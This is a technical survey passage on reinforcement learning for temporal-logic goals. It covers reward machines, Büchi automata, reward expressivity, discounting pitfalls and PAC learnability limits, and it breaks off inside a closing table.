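In a small office, the agent had four tasks, including delivering coffee and patrolling four locations, without breaking any decorations. Over 60 trials, CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally, while HRM started faster but settled on worse policies. Plain Q-learning fell further behind in a grid world based on Minecraft, where the agent had to make ten objects from raw materials. Rewards there were so rare that the paper calls Q-learning alone hopeless. In the third setting, the agent had to touch moving balls in a given order, and CRM again found the best policies.

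The fourth setting was a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, it had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible. CRM averaged 9 laps by the end of training and HRM about 6, because HRM ran at full speed to each point and overshot. The plain learner was no better than random even after 30 million steps, which took over three days. The other task, which Toro Icarte and colleagues designed to suit HRM, was to run to a distant point past four intermediate ones. HRM reached it in under 90 steps, whereas CRM took 120 in some runs and was unreliable. In this task, pretending to be in another memory state rarely produced a reward.

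Shaping helped CRM and plain Q-learning in the two grid worlds but did not help in the continuous settings. The extra learning also takes computing time, because at each step CRM makes one update per memory state and HRM makes one per transition.

### When a temporal goal becomes a target state

Some temporal goals become ordinary target states once the agent has memory. A goal's class in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy determines what the trajectory must do in a deterministic automaton, where each observation leads to exactly one next memory state.

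| Class | Condition on the memory states | Robot goal |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Reach an accepting one | F depot |
| Safety | Never reach a rejecting one | G ¬wet |
| Obligation | Combine such conditions, for example reach *done* and never reach *failed* | F(parcel ∧ F depot) ∧ G ¬wet |
| Recurrence | Visit accepting ones infinitely often | G F charger |
| Persistence | Visit rejecting ones only finitely often | F G charger |
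| Reactivity | Combine recurrence and persistence conditions | G F stop → G F charger |

A goal reduces to reaching a set of memory states exactly when it is a guarantee property. If reaching a memory state is enough for success, then the trajectory up to that point proves success, as the definition requires. Conversely, the automaton for a guarantee property can send every history that proves success to a single accepting memory state. The target in the product is then any pair with that memory state, wherever the robot is.

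The methods for avoidance and reach-avoid goals also apply to the product. For G ¬wet, the agent has to stay in the product's feasible set. The robot's full goal is a reach-always-avoid problem, with *done* as the target and *failed* as the region to avoid.

### Büchi acceptance

Rewriting the formula is not enough for goals that never finish. G F charger rewrites to itself after every observation, so the formula is the same for a robot that visits the charger daily and one that never does. The automaton also has to mark the visits, which it can do with two memory states, *at charger* (accepting) and *elsewhere*. Under **Büchi acceptance**, the automaton accepts a trajectory if it visits an accepting memory state infinitely often.

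No deterministic Büchi automaton can represent F G charger. Suppose one did. A robot that stays on the charger satisfies the goal, so the automaton must reach an accepting state after some finite time. Now let the robot leave for one step, return, and wait until the automaton reaches an accepting state again. If the robot repeats this forever, the automaton accepts the trajectory, even though the robot keeps leaving the charger.

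One solution is an automaton that starts in *not yet*, where the robot's position has no effect, and at some point jumps to *settled*, which is accepting. The jump is a guess that the robot will stay on the charger from then on. If the robot is ever off the charger after the jump, the automaton moves to a rejecting state and remains there. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes the guess by choosing the jump as an extra action when it is ready to stay.

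Guessing can cause problems when outcomes are random. For example, an automaton for F depot could begin by guessing whether the robot will first arrive after an odd or an even number of steps. One of the two guesses is correct for each trajectory that reaches the depot, so the automaton accepts the right trajectories. But if the robot sometimes skids, the number of steps is unpredictable and either guess may be wrong, so the chance of acceptance in the product is lower than the true satisfaction probability. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) therefore uses automata that are "good for MDPs", in which guessing does not lower the best achievable probability.

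A common choice is a **limit-deterministic Büchi automaton**, which can guess only in an initial part and is deterministic after it jumps to the part that contains the accepting states. The automaton for F G charger has this form. The main alternative, a deterministic Rabin automaton, avoids guessing but has a more complicated acceptance condition, which requires the trajectory to visit some memory states infinitely often and others only finitely often. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, argue that limit-deterministic automata avoid difficulties that affected earlier methods based on Rabin automata. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses limit-deterministic automata.

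### Accepting end components

In a finite environment, even a goal that never finishes reduces to reaching a target, but the target depends on the environment as well as the formula. An end component is a set of states in the product, with a choice of allowed actions in each, such that those actions never lead out of the set and can take the agent from any state in it to any other. An **accepting end component** is one that contains an accepting memory state. Once inside, the agent can visit that state infinitely often with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the goal is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, which *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) describes as a well-known result in probabilistic model checking.

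Suppose the goal is G ¬wet ∧ G F charger, and the robot skids with probability 0.1 whenever it drives off a tile next to the wet floor. The parcel tile, the empty tile and the charger are not next to the wet floor, so they form an accepting end component if the robot moves only among them. To reach these tiles, the robot has to leave the start tile once and risk a skid, so the highest probability of satisfying the goal is 0.9. If the robot keeps returning to the depot, it eventually skids, as in the earlier loop.

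A learning agent starts without information about where these components are. Hahn and colleagues show how to reduce satisfying such a goal with probability 1 to reaching a target with probability 1, without first building a model of the environment. Their method extends to maximising the probability of satisfying the goal when that probability cannot be 1.

### Rewarding progress around a cycle

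Even with a suitable automaton, the agent may never reach an accepting state by chance. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) addresses this problem for goals with several recurring parts. Its automaton records which parts the agent has completed recently, and the agent receives a reward for completing any part it has not completed recently.

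Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) reward partial progress more generally in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*. Their method, CyclER, lists all the paths through the automaton that lead from the initial state to an accepting state, or from one accepting visit to the next, without looping back on themselves along the way. Each transition on a path of n transitions gives a reward of 1/n. To stop the agent from collecting rewards by repeating one part of the task, each transition is rewarded only once between visits to an accepting state.

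In one of their examples, the agent must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one. Suppose that it reaches red and then green before the run ends. There are three ways to complete the first round:

- Red, green and yellow all at once, which pays nothing for this run.
- Red, then yellow and green together, which pays 1/2 for reaching red.
- Red, then green, then yellow, which pays 1/3 for each of the first two, or 2/3 in total.

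After the run, CyclER picks the path with the highest total, so it does not commit in advance to a path that the environment makes impossible, such as one that requires the agent to be in two separate regions at once.

Shah and colleagues tested agents that could also receive other rewards, such as small bonuses scattered around the environment. They compared CyclER with LCER, an earlier method that rewards only visits to an accepting state. The table gives the average number of such visits per run.

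| Method | Flat world | Coloured zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| LCER | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LCER, trained without the other rewards | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

With LCER, the agents ignored the formula and pursued the other rewards. In the flat world, they collected 103.4 on average, compared with 45.3 with CyclER. In the last two environments, CyclER also used a measure of distance to the next region, so the cycles alone may not explain its advantage there. Two visits in a run also do not show that the policy would repeat the cycle forever.

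### What finite memory rules out

A reward machine can distinguish only histories that a finite automaton can distinguish, so it can recognize only regular languages. Suppose the robot must deliver exactly as many parcels as it has collected, with no upper limit. If the automaton has m memory states, at least two of the counts 0, 1, …, m must lead to the same memory state. The automaton will treat both counts identically, so it will misclassify one of them. Limiting the number of parcels solves this problem because the automaton can then have a memory state for each possible count.

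This limit doesn't apply to LTL, because every LTL formula has a finite automaton. The practical problem is the automaton's size. Visiting ten places in any order takes 1,024 memory states, one for each set of places still to visit, and CRM would make about a thousand updates for every real step. In the worst case, the size of a limit-deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

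Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, replace the automaton with a neural network trained to predict, from the history so far, whether the agent will satisfy the goal. A second network chooses the actions, using the first network's internal features in place of the memory state. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, a simple classifier recovered the true memory state from these features 99.6% of the time. The method also earned more reward than CyclER (0.0905 against 0.0724), but it learned more slowly.

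They also tried a counting task, in which the agent had to do one errand n times and then another n times, for as large an n as possible. To use CyclER, they had to cap n at 15, which already required 137 memory states. CyclER reached n = 2, while the new method reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and got stuck at n = 1 in the other. Their proof that the features can replace the memory state covers only goals that the agent achieves by reaching an accepting state once. It also assumes that any two memory states give noticeably different chances of success.

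### Counters, guards and clocks

Another way around the limit is to extend the machine's memory with counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero, as in *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023). To check that an agent observes A some number of times, then B, then C as many times as A, the machine needs only two non-terminal states and one counter. It adds 1 for each A, subtracts 1 for each C, and gives the reward when the counter returns to zero. With two counters, such a machine can in principle perform any computation.

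In one task from Bester and colleagues, an agent had to collect all the mail, make one coffee for each item, and deliver everything. Their machine used two counters and three non-terminal states regardless of the amount of mail, while the equivalent reward machine grew with the maximum amount. On a letter-counting task with 40 trials per method, their agent also needed fewer steps to learn than agents with reward machines, which had to learn a separate policy for each number. But the counter values are still part of the product's state. Bester and colleagues keep the product finite by limiting the length of each episode, and the agent still has to learn what to do at each count. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) gets a similar increase in expressiveness by building reward machines on a program-monitoring language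 that has its own memory.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) changes the machine's input instead. An ordinary reward machine needs someone to write a labelling function for each environment. In a symbolic reward machine, each transition has a guard, a condition on the raw state such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3". The machine therefore works with standard environments that output only states and rewards. It is no more powerful than an ordinary reward machine with the right labels, and in their tests the two gave identical results from the same random seeds. Both did much better than a standard deep learning agent that received the last 100 states as input. The designer still has to specify the regions in the guards, unless the agent learns the machine as well.

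To enforce a deadline, an automaton must keep track of elapsed time. If time passes in steps, an automaton for "after any stop signal, get to the charger within 10 steps" needs 12 memory states, because it can count the steps since the oldest unanswered signal. If the time between observations can be any real number, no finite set of memory states can record it exactly. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express such requirements by replacing propositions with inequalities on measured values and attaching time intervals to the temporal operators.

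*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates STL formulas into automata with clocks. When an event starts a new deadline, the machine adds an entry with its own clock to a list that forms part of the agent's state. The machine also treats a measurement close to a threshold as only partly satisfying the condition, which encourages the agent to leave a margin. A policy with a return of 1 provably satisfies the formula with probability 1. However, only a policy that earns the full reward from the first step has that return, so the result has little bearing on tasks that take time to complete.

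They tested the machines on five simulated control tasks, including a robotic hand and a cart with a pole. The agent had to move to a region on one side and then to one on the other, without going too far in either direction. In a harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. For comparison, they trained agents that received the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements, and one with a recurrent network. On the easier version, the agents with reward machines soon satisfied the formula every time, and the others were competitive in only one environment. With the deadline, the other agents did much worse, while those with reward machines still achieved optimal or nearly optimal success rates.

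The list of clocks can grow without limit, so Bozkurt and colleagues cap it at 50 entries. When the list is full, the machine discards any new entry and treats the corresponding requirement as failed. An agent with many overlapping deadlines may therefore lose reward even if it meets them all.

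## Which temporal goals a reward function can express

Even with a reward machine, a learning algorithm maximises expected return, while the designer of a temporal goal wants to maximise the probability of satisfying it. Whether these two objectives lead to the same policies depends on the goal and on how the agent adds up its rewards.

### The reward hypothesis

Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Testing this hypothesis first requires defining what it means for a reward function to express a goal.

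A reward function could be said to express a goal if it makes the designer's desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that this makes the question trivial, at least for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. The designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action the desired policy would take, and 0 otherwise. But to write that reward function, the designer must already know what to do in every state, so the agent has nothing left to work out.

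A stricter requirement is that the reward function make all the acceptable policies optimal and no others. An even stricter one is that it rank every pair of policies correctly. Skalse and Abate favour the ranking requirement, because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy and so need a reward function that also compares imperfect ones correctly. Any of these requirements can apply to one known environment or to every environment with the same states and actions.

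### Goals that depend on an earlier choice

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) mostly uses the notion of acceptable policies, in a single known environment. It considers only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on history.

One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, like two rooms, left and right, that each have a red and a green button. The acceptable policies are the two that press different colours in the two rooms. If both are optimal, red and green must be equally good in the left room, because one policy presses red there and the other presses green. The same holds in the right room. Any combination of these choices is therefore optimal, including pressing red in both rooms, which is not acceptable.

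The goal "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for the same reason. Four policies satisfy it, one for each direction. If all four are optimal, then every direction is optimal on every tile, so moving at random is optimal too. In both examples, whether a choice is right depends on an earlier choice. If the state includes the agent's previous direction, the designer can reward each move that repeats it.

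In another of their counterexamples, which has little to do with memory, one policy is acceptable and another is not, though they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies always earn the same return, so no reward function can separate them.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They found a polynomial-time algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function or determines that none exists, and ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function. The share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

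They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which of these environments the agent will face may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward function.

### Goals about what could happen

Skalse and Abate study modal tasks, almost all of which have this problem. A modal task depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent never has to go back, but it must not go through a door that locks behind it.

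A designer who knows the building can use an ordinary reward function that penalises every state from which there is no way back. Another building has different states of this kind, so that reward function may not work there. Skalse and Abate prove that, for each fixed transition function, some reward function ranks all policies as the modal task does, but that no single reward function does so for every transition function unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

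Linear temporal logic (LTL) can't express goals about what remains possible, because a formula describes only what happens on a trajectory. Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic (CTL) can express them. One reason to want such goals is that simulations are imperfect. An agent that learns in simulation to avoid states from which it could quickly become unsafe may cope better with a simulator error than one that avoids only the unsafe states.

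Skalse and Abate also prove that a single reward function can rank policies by several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, such as "minimise collisions, and save energy only when that makes no difference to collisions".

### How discounting changes the goal

Even for a goal as simple as F depot, an ordinary discounted reward can favour the policy with the lower satisfaction probability.

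Suppose a robot can get to the depot in two ways. Policy A takes a steep ramp, which gets the robot there at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. Policy B waits at an automatic door, which opens with probability 0.1 at each step and gives the robot immediate access to the depot. B reaches the depot with probability 1, so it is better for F depot.

Now let the agent receive a reward of 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.9. A is worth 0.9. If p is the chance that the door opens at each step, B is worth

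p + γ(1 − p)p + γ²(1 − p)²p + … = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With p = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. The agent therefore takes the ramp and gets stuck one time in ten.

Raising γ to 0.99 solves the problem for this door but not for a slower one. The agent chooses B only if B's value, given in the table, exceeds 0.9.

| Chance that the door opens | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
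| 0.1 per step | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 per step | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 per step | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Safety goals have the opposite problem, because discounting gives distant violations little weight. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 when it first touches the wet floor. One policy takes a single risk of 0.1 at the start and is safe afterwards. Another takes a risk of 0.01 at every step, so it will eventually touch the wet floor with probability 1. At γ = 0.9, the first policy has a value of −0.10 and the second about −0.09, so the agent chooses the second.

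In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) ask whether a better-designed reward function could avoid this. In their setting, the designer knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities, and must choose a reward function whose optimal policies all maximise the satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities are. This requirement is weaker than a correct ranking because it concerns only the optimal policies, but it has to hold across many environments.

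Their first theorem is that no discounted reward meets this requirement for reachability goals such as F depot. The ramp and the door are enough to illustrate the proof, which is by contradiction. Suppose a suitable reward function and discount factor exist.

1. Let the ramp always work and the door never open. Only the ramp reaches the depot, so its return must exceed the return from waiting forever by some margin ε.
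2. Now let the door open with a tiny probability at each step. Waiting reaches the depot with probability 1, but usually after a very long time. Until then, the trajectory is the same as waiting forever, and discounting makes everything after that negligible. The return from waiting therefore hardly changes.
3. Finally, lower the ramp's chance of success to just below 1, so that its return still exceeds that of waiting. The ramp now has the higher return but the lower satisfaction probability, which contradicts the assumption.

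The proof doesn't restrict what the reward can depend on, so it also covers reward machines and rewards based on the agent's entire history. Giving the reward more memory therefore cannot overcome the limitation of a fixed discount. Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for safety goals.

### Rewarding the long-run average

An alternative is to maximise the limit-average reward, which is the expected reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. Alur and colleagues' second theorem is that reward machines with this objective can express both reachability and safety goals. For F depot, the machine gives a reward of 0 until the robot reaches the depot and 1 on every step after that. A trajectory that reaches the depot has a long-run average of 1, however late it arrives, and any other trajectory has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the satisfaction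 probability, which is 0.9 for the ramp and 1 for the door. For G ¬wet, the machine gives a reward of 1 on every step until the robot touches the wet floor, and 0 afterwards.

Their third theorem shows that this approach fails for G F charger if the machine's only inputs are propositions. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step on the charger. A robot that takes a ramp to the charger, gets there with probability 0.9 and then stays there receives an average reward of 0.9 per step. A robot that returns to the charger every ten steps receives an average of only 0.1, although it satisfies the goal with probability 1.

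The designer could reward the robot on every step as long as its last visit was no more than 100 steps ago. The reliable robot would earn 1, but one that returns every 1,000 steps would earn only about 0.1. Alur and colleagues prove that every finite machine has this weakness. The machine has to give more reward for charging constantly than for never charging, and because it has finitely many cycles, there is a smallest difference between the two. If a reliable robot's visits are rare enough, it earns almost the same as one that never charges, so a risky policy that charges constantly when it succeeds will earn more.

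This proof rules out a single machine that works in every environment. Alur and colleagues left open whether the designer could build a separate machine for each set of states, actions and labels, still without knowing the transition probabilities.

### A machine built for its environment

In 2024, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* showed how to translate every LTL formula into a reward. The paper first shows that the reward needs memory, using the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can idle at its starting point or drive to the station and back. A memoryless reward can't distinguish making one trip and then idling forever from never making the trip, because one trip has no effect on an infinite average. This holds even if the designer knows every transition probability. A machine that counts the trips as zero, one or more than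 one can give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

The general translation uses accepting end components, the parts of the product MDP in which the agent can satisfy the goal forever. The machine selects one action for each state, such that following these actions keeps the agent visiting an accepting state. It gives a reward of 1 for every step while the agent keeps to the selected actions, and stops giving reward if the agent deviates. Rewarding the agent just for being inside an accepting end component would not be enough, because the agent could stay there without satisfying the goal. For the goal G ¬wet ∧ G F charger, the parcel tile, the empty tile and the charger formed such a component, but a robot could enter it and park on the empty tile. The machine might instead select the loop between the empty tile and the charger. The reward no longer depends on how often the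 robot charges, so a long loop gives as much reward as a short one.

Finding these components requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the designer doesn't know which are possible, the machine records every transition it observes and computes the components from those. At first it may reward a loop from which the robot can skid, because no skid has been observed there yet. If the robot keeps repeating the loop, it will eventually skid with probability 1, and the machine will then correct its list of components. The mistaken rewards stop after finitely many steps, so they don't affect the long-run average.

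This doesn't contradict Alur and colleagues' third theorem, because the new machine takes states and actions as input as well as propositions. The table shows which kinds of reward lead to the highest satisfaction probability whatever the transition probabilities are.

| Goal | Discounted reward with any memory | Average reward, machine observes only propositions | Average reward, machine built for the environment |
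|---|---|---|---|
| F depot | no | yes | yes |
| G ¬wet | no | yes | yes |
| G F charger | no | no | yes |

The translation also works for imperfect policies. If a policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible, so is its probability of satisfying the goal. The main drawback is the machine's size, because it needs exponentially many memory states to record which transitions it has observed. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs hardly more memory than the automaton for the goal.

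*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* instead addresses an agent that learns over a single unbroken run. It covers only absolute liveness goals, such as F depot and G F charger. A trajectory that satisfies one of these goals still satisfies it after any finite history is added in front. Alpern and Schneider rejected this property as a definition of liveness, which they defined more broadly.

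The method was first designed for environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other, where the probability of satisfying such a goal is always 0 or 1. The risky ramp described earlier cannot exist there, because it can leave the robot stuck. The automaton can still get stuck even if the robot can't, so the method uses reward machines that avoid this. In experiments, it reliably found optimal policies without resetting the environment, including where earlier methods failed. It can also optimize a second average reward among the policies that are best for the formula, which gives the formula strict priority.

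### Keeping a discount

Most learning algorithms rely on discounting, so researchers have also tried to limit the damage it does. Many of their guarantees, including the one Oura and colleagues give for their method, hold only for a discount factor sufficiently close to 1. In the door example, the factor must be above about 0.988 if the door opens with probability 0.1 per step, and above about 0.9989 if the probability is 0.01. The designer doesn't know these probabilities in advance. In practice, people choose a large value and hope it is large enough, though a larger value also makes learning slower and less stable.

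For goals that recur forever, raising the discount factor may not help at all. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state. One policy is certain to succeed and then visits an accepting state every two steps. The other succeeds with probability α and then visits one at every step, but otherwise fails for good. Counting from the first visit, their values are

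reliable: 1 / (1 − γ²)  risky: α / (1 − γ)

With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the risky policy has a value of about 90 and the other policy about 50. With the same α, the risky policy has the higher value for every γ above about 0.11, and its value approaches 1.8 times the other's as γ approaches 1.

Making the discount depend on the state fixes this. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a smaller discount factor γ₁ in accepting states and a larger one, γ₂, everywhere else. Each accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ₁. With γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.999, the reliable policy has a value of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.999), or about 0.99, and the risky one has a value of 0.9. As the factors approach 1 in a suitable way, the value of a policy approaches its satisfaction probability.

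Voloshin and colleagues go further with **eventual discounting**, which applies γ in accepting states and no discount elsewhere, so the time between visits does not affect the value. The reliable policy is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the risky one α/(1 − γ), so the reliable policy has the higher value for every γ.

Eventual discounting can still favor the wrong policy, because a policy may visit accepting states many times and then fail. Suppose that under one policy a robot returns to the charger 100 times and then always breaks down. At γ = 0.99, this policy's value multiplied by 1 − γ is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Under a second policy, the robot keeps returning to the charger forever with probability 0.6 and otherwise never returns, which scores 0.6. The agent would therefore choose the first policy, even though it is certain to fail. At γ = 0.999, the first policy's score falls to about 0.10,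 and the agent correctly chooses the second.

Voloshin and colleagues prove a general bound on this error. The policy that is best under eventual discounting satisfies the goal with a probability within 2 log(1/γ) · O of the highest possible, where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that eventually fail. But O depends on the environment, so the designer again can't tell in advance how large γ must be. Shah and colleagues, who use it in CyclER, describe eventual discounting as approximately optimal for a well-chosen γ.

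Without discounting between visits, the agent also gains nothing by reaching the next visit sooner, so acting and waiting can have equal value, as they did for the robot in the corridor.

### The case for reward

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that these failures come from too small a state or the wrong discount. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly what has to be true for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. They then use the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty:

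- **Completeness:** any two distributions are comparable, though the agent may be indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** preferences never go round in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.

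These conditions hold exactly when some utility function u assigns each history a number and the agent prefers whichever distribution has the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that a suitable reward then always exists if it may depend on the whole history h. The reward for the next transition t is the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). For F depot, u is 1 for histories that include a depot visit and 0 for all others, so the robot gets a reward of 1 on its first visit.

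This is consistent with Alur and colleagues' first theorem, although both results cover rewards that depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues sum changes in utility without discounting, while Alur and colleagues assume a fixed discount factor below 1.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t), which may depend on t. The utility then has the familiar recursive form, with h now standing for what follows t:

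u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

They prove that a Markov reward with such a discount exists if and only if all five axioms hold.

The delivery goal F(parcel ∧ F depot) violates the fifth axiom. On its own, a visit to the depot or the charger is worth 0. After a visit to the parcel tile, a visit to the depot is worth 1, while a visit to the charger is still worth 0. No factor γ(t) can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1. If the state includes the memory states *fetch* and *deliver*, the goal no longer violates the axiom, because the designer can reward the step from *deliver* to *done*.

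Bowling and colleagues deal with Abel and colleagues' counterexamples in a similar way. The example with two buttons violates the fifth axiom because the better choice in one room depends on the choice in the other, and enlarging the state removes the violation. In the example with the unreachable state, the two policies produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues assume that such policies are equally good under any goal, so they don't count a preference between them as a goal.

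Some goals violate the original four axioms however much memory is added, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained MDPs. For example, the robot might have to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its chance of touching the wet floor to at most 0.1.

| Option | Expected deliveries | Chance of touching the wet floor | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Bold | 2 | 0.2 | no |
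| Cautious, mixed equally with cautious | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Bold, mixed equally with cautious | 1.5 | 0.1 | yes |

The cautious option is better than the bold one, but an equal mixture of the two is better than the cautious option alone. This violates independence, so no single reward can represent the preference. By contrast, maximising the probability of satisfying a formula is consistent with these axioms if one applies them to infinite trajectories and assigns a utility of 1 to those that satisfy the formula and 0 to the rest.

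This defence of the hypothesis concedes a lot. A reward for the robot's delivery goal has to depend on more than the robot's current tile, and somebody has to specify what else to include, which a formula and its automaton can do. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the reward may require a complete memory of the past, and that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute the reward. The discount may also have to vary from one transition to another.

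The theorem also starts from preferences over finite histories, but no finite history settles whether a robot satisfies G F charger. Bowling and colleagues extend these preferences to policies by assuming that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, its finite histories are always at least as good. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes this as a natural choice but only one of several. It compares rewards to words in a language, with the preferences they stand for as their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions can express the same goal.

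## What can be guaranteed after finitely many trials

Even if a reward expresses a temporal goal exactly, the agent still has to learn a good policy from experience. A finite number of samples from the environment can miss a rare event, and for most temporal goals, whether a policy is perfect or useless can depend on one such event.

### Probably approximately correct

The usual standard for learning from samples is a **PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee**. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After some number N of sampled steps, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose value is within ε of the best achievable. For an LTL goal, a policy's value is the probability that it satisfies the formula. Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. Then at least 95% of training runs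 must produce a policy that satisfies it with probability 0.8 or more.

N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that the first H steps always determine whether it holds, for some fixed H. This excludes G ¬wet, F depot and G F charger. The result holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state without travelling there first.

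### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two environments, each with three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g and has two actions. Each action usually leaves it in g, but with a small probability p moves it to h or q, where it stays forever.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A | to h with probability p | to q with probability p |
| Environment B | to q with probability p | to h with probability p |

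The goal is F h. An agent that always takes the right action reaches h with probability 1, but the right action is different in each environment. The agent can tell the environments apart only by observing a move out of g, and the probability of observing one within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is about 63% if p is 0.001 and about 0.1% if p is one in a million.

An agent that has never observed the transition can't do well in both environments. Whatever policy it follows, some action will eventually take it out of g, and an action that leads to h in one environment leads to q in the other. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in A and B therefore add up to 1. The best possible value is 1 in each, so for ε below 0.5 the policy can be near-optimal in only one of them. Without the evidence, the algorithm must fail at least half the time in A or in B. Its overall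 failure probability there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ, and requiring this to be at most δ gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,300 steps when p is 0.001 and 2.3 million when p is one in a million. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no single N works for every environment.

The safety goal G ¬q fails for the same reason. The agent ends up in either h or q with probability 1, so it avoids q forever exactly when it reaches h. An algorithm with a guarantee for one goal would have the same guarantee for the other.

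Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. With such a formula, either a trajectory that is succeeding can still fail, however long it has succeeded, as with G ¬wet, or one that is failing can still succeed after any delay, as with F depot. With G F charger, both can happen. For each formula, they build a similar pair of environments in which the rare transition causes the late failure or success.

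They also tested 15 combinations of existing reward schemes and learning algorithms in these two environments and in a grid with traps. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

### When a tiny error matters

Littman and colleagues give an example that explains why discounted rewards are easier to learn. In a version with the delivery robot, the robot can park on either of two dry tiles. One is level, and on the other the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding onto the wet floor at each step. Parking on the level tile satisfies G ¬wet with probability 1, while parking on the other satisfies it with probability 0 because the robot will eventually slide. A learner whose estimate of the chance of sliding is off by one in a million can therefore choose a policy that is certain to fail.

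With a discounted penalty of 1 for touching the wet floor and γ = 0.99, the two tiles differ in value by only about 0.0001. In general, if the objective is a discounted reward, a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is near-optimal in the real environment. Alur and colleagues call objectives with this property robust, and independently proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all safety goals, which are not robust.

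Testing a finished policy has the same difficulty. If the robot has a constant risk of getting wet at each step, 1,000 dry steps show with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 0.3%, but no number of dry steps can show that it is zero.

### What each way out gives up

Researchers have obtained some guarantees by relaxing one of the theorem's requirements. Each relaxation changes what a developer can mean by saying that a trained agent "satisfies" G ¬wet.

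| Approach | What it gives up | What the claim can then mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a horizon H | Everything after step H | The agent probably stays dry for H steps almost as reliably as any policy could |
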